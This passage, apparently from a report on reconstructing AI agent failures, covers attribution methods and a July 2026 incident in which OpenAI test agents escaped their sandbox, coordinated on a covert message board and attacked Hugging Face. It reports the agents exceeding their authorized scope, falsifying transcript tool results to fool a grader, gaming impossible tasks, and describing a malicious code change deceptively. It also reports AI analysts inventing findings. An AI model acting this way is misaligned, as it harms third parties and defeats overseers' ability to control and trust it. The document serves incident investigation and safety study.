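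- *Preservation.* On notice of an incident, the provider stops deleting its copies of the affected runs within a day.
- *Reasoning.* If the provider normally returns only a summary of the chain of thought, an agreed investigator may read the full text.
- *Changes.* The provider discloses what it changed in the model, its standing instructions and its filters around the date of the incident.
- *Tool records.* Payment services and other tool vendors keep their logs at least as long as the company keeps its traces.
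- *Outside investigation.* The contract names who may call in an investigator, what that person may read and what they may publish. Neither the provider nor the deployer can veto the findings.

At PocketOS, terms like these would have given Jer Crane a way to request the missing context from the other companies involved.

A small shop will have to accept a large AI company's standard terms on most of this. Insurers, industry associations and large customers have more bargaining power, and the terms they win could spread to everyone else. Meanwhile, the shop can compare providers' published terms before choosing one and keep its own copy of everything that passes through its gateway. If a provider deletes its copies after 30 days, the shop's incident plan should state that deadline and name the person who sends the request.

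## Finding the cause from the record

Even if the shop has a sealed trace, a harness that can replay it and a provider that answers requests for evidence, somebody has to work out why $8,420 went to a customer who had paid $84.20. The order of work matters because evidence can disappear while people argue about theories, and an investigator who settles on a theory early tends to notice only what supports it.

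1. *Preserve what will disappear first.* The finance team noticed the loss at the end of the month, so the provider's 30-day copy may have only days left. The investigator asks for that copy, puts a hold on the shop's own traces, and copies them before anyone changes a tool or questions the agent.
2. *Build a timeline.* It combines the trace with the payment service's log, the mail log and the dates of recent changes to the model, tools and instructions. Each entry names the record it came from, so a conflict between two records stays visible.
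3. *Find the first departure from what the shop intended.* The investigator follows the wrong value backwards. The $8,420 at step 9 of the run came from the "8420" at step 4, which had no unit.
4. *Write down rival explanations* before testing any of them.
5. *Test them*, starting with those that the trace alone can rule out.
6. *State the confidence in each finding*, and list what remains open.

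The trouble began with a number the agent got at step 4 of the run. The agent had called the right tool and the number was correct, but the agent later began treating it as dollars. The note it drafted at step 8 could help show when this happened. If the note mentions a refund of $8,420, the agent had misread the amount before it used the refund tool.

The failed run alone also doesn't show why thousands of other refunds that month were correct, even though the lookup tool never returns a unit. The investigator should compare a few of those traces with the failed one. Suppose they show that the order page normally displays the price with a dollar sign, but the price was blank on this order's page. In that case, the tool's missing unit caused no harm until the price was missing too.

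| Explanation | What the trace would contain | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing in view gave the unit | No price and no mention of cents | Return "8420 cents" at step 4 |
| The customer hid an instruction | Text about the amount in the request | Substitute a plain request |
| The agent had the unit and overlooked it | "Cents" somewhere else in the context | Move the unit next to the number |
| The harness changed the amount | 84.20 in the model's output, 8420.00 in the outgoing call | Replay the harness with the recorded output |

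If the model's output already contains 8420.00, the investigator can reject the last explanation without running anything. That explanation still belongs on the list, because the agent isn't always at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs on a tool-use benchmark because something other than the agent's behavior had caused the failure.

### Changing one input and rerunning

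Reading the trace can show that the unit was missing, but not that its absence mattered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a finished transcript isn't enough to tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They ran into this problem in a collection of simulated attacks on agents, where 84.9% of the successful attacks had arrived through an outside service's response. That figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the test tasks they had classified delivered the attack that way.

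Counterfactual attribution avoids this problem by rerunning the agent from a recorded step, with and without a change to one input, and comparing the results. Suppose the shop does 20 reruns each way, and the agent issues $8,420 in 18 of those with the bare "8420" but only 1 of those with "8420 cents". If the unit made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries. The failure rates themselves are less certain, with 95% intervals of roughly 70% to 97% for "8420" and 1% to 24% for "8420 cents".

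So for this model, this harness and this order, adding the unit prevents most of the failures. The missing unit may still not be the only cause, or even the main one, because restoring the price on the order page or adding a sentence about units to the refund tool's description might also cut failures to 1 in 20. The reruns also don't explain why the model assumes dollars.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change, and the shop could learn something different from each:

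- *Healed history* repairs the error, as "8420 cents" does.
- *A placebo* is an edit of similar length that adds no information, such as "8420 total". It checks that the word "cents" matters and not just any extra word.
- *Injection* adds a fault to a run that went right. The shop could blank out the price in a correct refund and see whether it now fails.
- *A provenance swap* keeps the words identical but changes where they seem to come from.

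The last kind can have a large effect. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues moved wrong claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from users, tools or memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The refund agent might therefore have questioned "$8,420" in a tool's response but accepted it in its own draft note.

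Reruns also have to start from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment, using a fixed script instead of a model. The restored copies of each state always matched each other. But when tools failed at random 20% of the time, the copies differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states, because the snapshots didn't include the random number generator's position. An investigator should therefore compare unchanged reruns with the original run as well as with one another.

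A successful rerun may not have fixed anything. Luan and colleagues describe a task about how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, where the web pages the agents retrieved lacked the data. In one full rerun, the agents answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the automatic grader accepted it. Across all 536 failures, restarting the task up to three times fixed 6.9%, while a single correction aimed at a suspicious step fixed 20.2%. Evidence about where the error occurred therefore helps, but most failures remained after the correction.

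### Which choice committed the agent

Shah's Causal Agent Replay (CAR) tries to identify the choice that decided the outcome. It repeatedly reruns the agent from a given step to the end, with the model choosing again from the same context each time. If the outcome often changes, the choice at that step may have mattered. But in a rerun from an early step, the model also makes every later choice again, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. CAR therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by more than chance, which Shah calls the point of commitment.

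Measuring the effect of one step at a time can count part of the effect twice when a failure requires two mistakes. In one of Shah's tests, a run fails only if steps A and B both go wrong, and each does so 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing from A onward cuts the failure rate from 100% to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only B cuts it to 30%, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing both steps reduces the failure rate by only 0.91.

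CAR's answer is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It considers the steps in every possible order and averages what each one adds. Fixing A at its recorded mistake raises the failure rate from 9% to 30% if B is still free, and from 30% to 100% if B is already fixed:

`credit for A = ½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.30)] = 0.455`

B gets the same credit, for a total of 0.91. CAR estimated the two credits at 0.44 and 0.45, and gave almost none to a third step that played no part. Shah tested the methods only on two synthetic models with planted causes, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well CAR works on real agents.

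Letting the agent choose again would reveal very little about why the refund failed. Eighteen of 20 unchanged reruns fail, so no single choice stands out. The agent fails because of what a tool returned to it, and the shop would discover this only by using another of CAR's operations, which replaces a tool's result.

### How well automated attribution works

Reading long traces is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. They usually start with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The task is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

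Scores have risen a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used which earlier results, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests recent commercial models by simply prompting them with the transcripts. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that includes what each model received as well as what it wrote. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model and its harness together for the task.

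| Dataset | Method | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | DeFA, from Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, shorter automatically built runs | GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted by Zheng and colleagues | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, longer hand-crafted runs | Claude Opus 4.8, prompted by Zheng and colleagues | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA, from Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
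| TraceElephant | An agent that can also rerun steps, from Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | Model and harness trained together, from Su and colleagues | 70.8% | 28.9% |
| TraceElephant | Model trained alone, from Su and colleagues | 47.0% | 38.4% |

The 80.3% figure is the least relevant to real incidents because each of the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro has one known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), each failure was made by injecting one error into a successful run, and was kept only if the run then failed. Real incidents are usually messier, and on naturally occurring failures the best methods here still pick the wrong step about half the time or more.

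Chen and colleagues' most useful result for designers came from testing their method with less information. With full traces, it found the right step in 30% of runs. The rate fell to 19% without the models' inputs, and to 17% without inputs or descriptions of the system. They also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the original Who&When failures from outputs alone. This is good evidence, based on measurement, for storing the exact context.

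Accuracy can also be misleading when most labels fall on the last step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always picks the last step without reading the run. It was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of customer service runs. In most of those failures the agent had given up, and by convention the label went on the step where it stopped. Naagarajan and Streif also replayed 596 failures to look for an action that had made success impossible, and found such an action in only 11.1%. The share ranged from 0% to 87.4% across the agents and benchmarks they examined, so an investigator shouldn't assume that every failure has a decisive step.

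People disagree about the step as well. In a study by Luan and colleagues, three trained annotators all picked the same step in 74% of failures. Definitions of the decisive step also differ. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step in the refund case is probably step 4, if a tool's result counts as part of the step. TraceElephant instead defines it as the point where somebody responsible for catching an error failed to catch it, which might be step 9.

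Automated attribution is therefore good enough to suggest where to look, especially in a run of several hundred steps, and the investigator can test the suggestions with reruns. Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, reports a similar division of labor in incident response at Anthropic, where models are excellent at reading logs but still confuse correlation with causation.

### Chain of thought as evidence

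If the provider returned the model's reasoning, the investigator can read what the model wrote before the refund. A sentence such as "the customer paid $8,420" would be evidence of the misreading, but the absence of such a sentence would be much weaker evidence against it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out what influenced their answers. The researchers put hints in test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are now old and the percentages may not apply to newer ones, but an investigator still can't rule out a hidden instruction in the customer's message just because the agent's reasoning never mentions that message.

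Google DeepMind researchers found later that year that models have more trouble hiding their intentions when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning. A multi-step plan to break into a computer will probably leave traces in that reasoning. Copying a number from one tool to another doesn't require written reasoning, so the refund agent could have misread the unit without writing anything about it.

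Training can make an agent's chain of thought less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues on agents that cheated at programming tasks. One agent plainly wrote its plan to skip the tests in its chain of thought. But when the researchers strongly penalized such thoughts during training, models could learn to hide the cheating rather than stop. The penalty applies to what a model writes, so the model can avoid it by writing something else. A company choosing a provider should therefore ask whether the provider trains models on the content of their reasoning.

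An investigator can test a sentence in the agent's reasoning the same way as a tool's result. If the harness allows it, the investigator changes "the customer paid $8,420" to "the customer paid $84.20" and reruns the agent from that point. If the agent still refunds $8,420, that sentence probably didn't cause the action.

### What interpretability can add

Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One simple tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from those numbers.

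Zheng and colleagues used probes on small open-weight models that were reading other agents' transcripts. When asked for the failing step in the shorter Who&When runs, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was right at most 14.3% of the time with any of three prompts. A probe on its activations found the step 47.6% of the time, so the model had evidently picked up useful information that it didn't put into its answer. Such probes could lead to better automated analysts, but they reveal nothing about the agent that failed.

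Naagarajan and Streif measured how far an agent's internal activations in a failed run strayed from those in successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, this measure ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79% of the time, while a comparison of the text did so 55% of the time. The measure was poor at locating the failure within a run. On one set of runs, it picked the step labeled as the failure 12% of the time, while always picking the last step was correct 96% of the time. It also produces many false alarms. If 5% of runs fail and the operator accepts flagging 10% of the successful ones, only a quarter of the alerts will be real failures.

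The shop rents its model, so it can't examine the activations itself. Its provider could feed the stored context back through the same model version and use a probe to check whether the activations at step 9 reflect an amount in dollars or in cents. But a probe can pick up information that the model never used, so the provider would also have to alter the activations and see whether the refund changed.

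### Stating confidence

An investigation produces several findings, and they rarely deserve the same confidence. For the refund, the report might look like this:

| Finding | Evidence | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent sent $8,420 | The trace and the payment service's log agree | Practically certain |
| Nothing in view gave a unit or a price | The stored context, with a matching hash | Very high |
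| The missing unit made the error likely | 18 of 20 reruns against 1 of 20 | High, for this model version |
| The customer planted no instruction | None in the text, and a plain request changes nothing | High |
| The model generally reads bare numbers as dollars | One order | Low |

When an agent's run is long, the investigator may be unable to tell which of several steps caused the failure, and should then name them all. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of candidates containing the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. The set grows when the evidence is weak. The rate is guaranteed only if new failures resemble the ones used to calibrate the method, and an unusual incident may not.

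### Hindsight and the single root cause

The engineer who wrote the lookup tool had seen bare numbers like "8420" in thousands of refunds that went well. Readers of the refund trace already know how it ends, so the number looks to them like an obvious hazard, and the engineer may seem careless. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand.

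Comparing the failed run with successful ones is a good way to reduce hindsight bias. Another is to show a colleague the trace up to step 8, without the outcome, and ask whether anything looks wrong. If the colleague sees nothing, "the agent should have noticed" is a weak finding.

An incident may also have no single root cause. The refund error happened only because both the unit and the price were missing. Supplying either would have prevented it, so the reruns can't single out one as the cause. Real incidents can have several causes too. Ezell and colleagues recount how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, caused the problem together.

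Systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems, offers an alternative. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to look for causes at four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, supervision, and the organization. CAST, a method by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control. The investigator lists everything that should have prevented the harm and asks why each control fell short, given what people knew at the time.

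| Control | What it should have done | Why it fell short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup tool | Return an unambiguous amount | Nobody had required a unit |
| Refund tool | Reject a refund larger than the payment | It never compared the two |
| Testing before launch | Expose confusion about units | Every test order displayed a price |
| Finance review | Catch the loss quickly | It took place once a month |

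This list is more useful to the shop than a verdict on the model because each row suggests a repair. The repairs to the refund tool and the finance review would also catch errors unrelated to units. But the list can grow until nobody knows what to fix first. Reruns help the shop choose, because it can test each repair against the recorded failure and weigh the benefit against the cost.

### Rehearsing an investigation

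A team can test whether its records are good enough to reconstruct an incident before one happens. Someone picks a past run at random and gives its order number to a person who didn't build the agent. That person has to answer the four questions about actions, inputs, authority and reasons using only the records. Choosing the run at random tests the records the deployment produces on an ordinary day, rather than those from an incident the team thought to stage.

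The team should write down:

- how long it took to find the run, and then to answer each of the four questions
- which questions stayed open, and which missing record would have settled them
- how often the investigator needed the developers' help
- whether a second person, working separately, reached the same answers

Zhang and colleagues report that three experts spent 84.3 hours labeling 184 logs for Who&When, or about 27 minutes per log, to name the agent, the step and the reason. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. Their pace is a rough yardstick for other investigations. If the shop's investigator needs two days for a 12-step refund, most of that time is probably going into finding records and working out what they mean.

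One successful rehearsal is weak evidence that other runs can be reconstructed. Even if ten randomly chosen runs can all be fully reconstructed, the share of all runs that can't be could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Thirty successes in a row lower that limit to about 10%. Nearly all randomly chosen runs will have gone well, so they test the record more than the investigator's ability to diagnose a fault. The shop should occasionally slip in a run with a planted fault, such as a blank price in a test order, and see whether the investigator finds it.

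Any question that only a developer could answer should count as unanswered, because that developer may have left by the time a real incident happens.

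## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three groups have since reconstructed the event from different records: Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a joint team from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI. Outsiders can therefore compare three accounts of the incident, whereas they usually have only one account of an agent failure and no way to check it.

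### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents ran in isolated environments with no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package repository that OpenAI hosted.

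Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the repository. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

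OpenAI reports that the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the repository, then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. From July 11 to July 13 they worked their way into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran commands on 41 workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

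### Three sets of records

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main records | The agents' logs from an outside machine, and its own platform logs | Logs of its research systems, transcripts, and records of earlier training | About 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, and 1.2 million message board entries |
| Period | July 9 to 13 | April to July | Mostly July 7 to 13 |
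| Best at establishing | What the agents did to Hugging Face | How the agents got out, and what they had learned in training | How the agents worked together, and the reasons they wrote down |
| Main weakness | Had to infer the agents' motives | Investigated its own conduct | Depended on OpenAI for its data |

Hugging Face had not run the agents, so it had no trace to start from. But the agents had taken over a machine elsewhere on the internet and used it as a base, and Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion. The company matched those logs to its own and recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to its summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Much of this record therefore exists only because the agents left logs where Hugging Face could reach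 them.

The agents had also encoded much of what they sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that staff recovered after working out the encoding. Investigators may learn how to read raw records only later, which is a good reason to keep them as well as the alerts and summaries that software derives from them.

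Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that every destructive request the agents made to the cloud provider was a dry run, which simulates a change without carrying it out. A log that recorded only the names of the requests would have made these dry runs look like real attempts at destruction.

### Models that refused the evidence

The log contained 17,600 actions, too many for anyone to read in the time available. Hugging Face gave it to AI analysis agents, which sorted real damage from decoys and listed the credentials involved. The company says this took hours instead of days.

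Hugging Face's first attempt to analyze the log with a model failed. The analysis required sending the model real attack commands, and the safety filters on commercial models blocked them because the filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

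Filters on GPT-5.6 Sol also hindered METR and Redwood's analysis inside OpenAI until OpenAI supplied a version without them. Wijk and colleagues call that version crucial to their work. A company under attack at the weekend probably can't get a provider to supply one.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it. It isn't asking providers to drop their filters. A company too small to run a large model could instead ask its provider in advance for access suited to security work. Either way, when the company rehearses an investigation, it should include some hostile material. The shop in the refund example could plant a customer message with a hidden instruction and check whether its analysis model will process it.

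### How two investigations became one

OpenAI didn't recognize its own agents in Hugging Face's announcement. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16.

On July 19, an alert about unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems led to a separate investigation. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after detecting that an attacker had taken them. It also told OpenAI that it had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package repository in its own investigation.

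Each company had held part of the evidence for days, and neither could have made the connection alone. They made it because both had recorded exactly which credentials and accounts were involved. If Hugging Face had already found OpenAI's address by July 17, comparing lists that day would have saved three days. The delay mattered because agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure on July 19.

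### Checking whether the record was complete

The METR and Redwood team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had chosen these by searching for known signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's address.

Wijk and colleagues tested this selection by drawing messages at random from the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, a simple method that other investigators could copy. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity. A search for known signs had missed most of the agents involved.

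For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by searching for any agent that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. They estimate their data captures a little over 90% of activity on the board. With only 100 messages sampled, 93% is compatible with a true figure from about 86% to 97%.

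Part of the remainder disappeared when the agents' environments reset and erased recent steps. One agent found its own messages but had no memory of sending them. Some transcripts also seem to end too early. The check doesn't cover agents that communicated only elsewhere, though the team believes they accounted for a small minority of the traffic.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions and gave only rough start and end times for each run. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the rest in the time available. The team therefore searched for timestamps that agents happened to see, for instance in a website's response, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the neighboring ones. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, in a stretch with few timestamps.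 Many of the timestamps existed only because the agents had internet access they were not supposed to have. This work would have been unnecessary if the harness had recorded the time of each step.

The reconstructed times agree well with OpenAI's timeline. The team dates the discovery of Hugging Face credentials to around 09:40 on July 10, and OpenAI dates it to 09:41. The team places the first command that an agent ran on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 on July 11, and OpenAI places it at 16:07. This isn't a fully independent check, because the team took some technical details from the companies' timelines.

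### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts agree on the outline of the attack but not on every detail:

- *When the agents took over the outside machine.* Hugging Face dates their first commands there to 04:01 UTC on July 9, according to noze. OpenAI puts the first at 08:30. Hugging Face's logs came from the machine itself, so its time is probably the better one, and OpenAI may have missed some early activity.
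- *How many credentials the agents found on July 10.* OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.
- *How many attackers there were.* Hugging Face describes an autonomous agent working through many short-lived environments. The transcripts show about 700 agents with separate tasks, which recruited one another and divided up the work. From Hugging Face's position they looked like one intruder.

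The most important disagreement is about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their tests, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions. The stolen data fits this explanation, since the five customer datasets the agents accessed appear to be connected to such tests.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack grew out of the agents' attempts to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled about 60 as mainly wanting to understand the scoring and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' runs. The team had no time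 to check these labels carefully, and many agents expressed an interest in both.

The team's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept attacking. It also changes the repair. If the agents wanted to steal solutions, OpenAI should put the solutions out of reach, but that would do little if they were trying to get past a check that didn't exist. Hugging Face could not have discovered what the agents were trying to do from their actions, because the evidence was in the chain of thought and the messages.

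Those records also make it unusually clear whether anyone had authorized the attack. The instructions limited each agent to the specified weakness. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but joined because their peers were doing it. Many were carrying out assignments from other agents, but no person had authorized the agents that gave the first assignments.

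### Falsified transcripts

Because the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, many tried to make them misleading. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool results that an agent falsified. Some of these transcripts show a different command from the one the machine ran.

All the cases the team found were small tests and easy to recognize. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the grader, and the team found only rare, weak signs that they meant to deceive people. The agents also tried to alter earlier parts of their transcripts but apparently had not succeeded by July 13. The team can't rule out subtler falsification, since the best examples would be the hardest to find. Its automated search also missed at least one case that the researchers already knew about.

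A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because the harness recorded the false results exactly as it received them. The evidence came mostly from the agents' chain of thought, which they left unaltered and where some of them wrote, after a successful test, that the trick had worked. Designers can't count on agents continuing to leave such evidence, especially if later models learn that graders read their reasoning. A separate recorder that the agent can't reach would be a safer check.

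OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but the team found false results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a record other than those transcripts. The two reports came out on the same day, and neither addresses the discrepancy.

The falsified results were found only during the third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and the initial agreement was for a single two-day visit. If the investigation had ended after that visit, the public would probably have read a report that treated every transcript as genuine.

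### AI analysts that made mistakes

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free model use for this. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only a small part of it.

The agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up. In a search for agents that had considered alerting a human, only three to six of the ten results were real. (None of those agents went on to alert anyone.)

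The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had described the change in harmless-sounding terms. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second look, another analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

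The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that it lied to them, though they saw no specific sign of it. Running an open-weight model from another developer inside OpenAI's offices would have been a useful check. Hugging Face had used an open-weight model because it had to. Its analysis was much faster, but deserves some of the same caution because it also relied on AI to interpret the logs.

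Still, the team could not have done this work in six days without AI. It is sensible to let such agents search and count, as long as a person reads the original passage behind any important finding.

### Three warnings that did not stop it

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble on at least three occasions before the attack.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 26 | An agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
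| June 27 | A security alert, which they traced to agents using the repository to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Evidence that agents had gained administrator control of the repository | OpenAI replaced the repository, closed the flaw and resumed testing on July 7 |

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again. They had a new message board later that day.

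The June warning is the strongest counterexample to the case for better records. Responders had the evidence and interpreted it correctly, but the test went on. A more detailed trace would not have helped them much. They needed a rule, agreed in advance, that agents found communicating in secret and probing the network must be stopped until someone understands why they are doing it.

On July 5, by contrast, a fuller investigation might well have helped. The responders looked into how the agents had gained control, then fixed that flaw. OpenAI says the incident response leaders did not grasp the message board's significance at the time. Anyone who read the agents' reasoning would have seen that they were looking for any way out of impossible tasks, so closing off one way was unlikely to stop them for long.

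Hugging Face had a similar problem. According to noze, several of the company's security tools raised signals during the attack, but nothing combined them into an alarm of the right severity. About 44% of the recovered actions took place on July 11, a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

It is a fair criticism of reconstruction that the records existed all along and nobody used them in time to protect Hugging Face. But the same records can also be used for monitoring. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, such a test is easy to pass in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't say how often the monitor raises false alarms.

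The missed warnings therefore support pairing records with monitoring more than they support doing without records. Monitoring could have flagged the agents in May or June, but someone also needed the authority to stop them, and OpenAI still needed an investigation to find out why they kept trying.

### What the findings changed

OpenAI's action plan covers security, monitoring, training and incident response. Much of the security work didn't depend on a detailed reconstruction. Once OpenAI knew that agents had escaped through the package repository, it had enough reason to remove the repository from that environment and tighten the network rules.

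The changes to incident response come more directly from the missed warnings. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing down who may stop a test and which kinds of agent behavior require escalation, including unauthorized communication between agents. Under such rules, staff would presumably have stopped the June test.

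The changes to training needed the most investigation. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from millions of past runs and found that training had sometimes rewarded the behavior behind the attack. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it copied the hidden original and received full credit. During one training run for the internal model, the rate at which agents shared unauthorized data with one another rose sharply. OpenAI plans to set thresholds at which it will intervene during training and to train agents to be wary of messages from unverified sources.

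ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI has blocked the evaluation, but its published plan doesn't include screening impossible tasks out of future evaluations. Adding that step might be one of the easiest fixes available.

At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the team had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The attack faded well before Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, and OpenAI's timeline doesn't mention it. The stop may have been an accident, and it may have limited the damage more than any safeguard did.

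Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to rerun the main model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and says that its own researchers cannot use it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the team from testing whether the agents would still attack if one condition changed, such as being told that no grader would read their transcripts. The team's conclusions about motive therefore rest on what the agents wrote.

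### How independent the investigation was

There are good reasons to question the independence of the METR and Redwood investigation, and the investigators disclose most of them. OpenAI chose the dates they examined. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems and how it had responded. It therefore also excluded why the three warnings had failed to stop the agents.

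OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the team's private version, and suggested changes of emphasis and tone. The team took no fee but accepted the free model use. In a footnote, they write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but that they stand by their conclusions.

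Some of the evidence supports the team's credibility. The team published its doubts about its own data and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important without disclosure in the text. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the team found the falsified results during those extra visits. The report is probably trustworthy about what the agents did, but readers shouldn't take it as an assessment of OpenAI.

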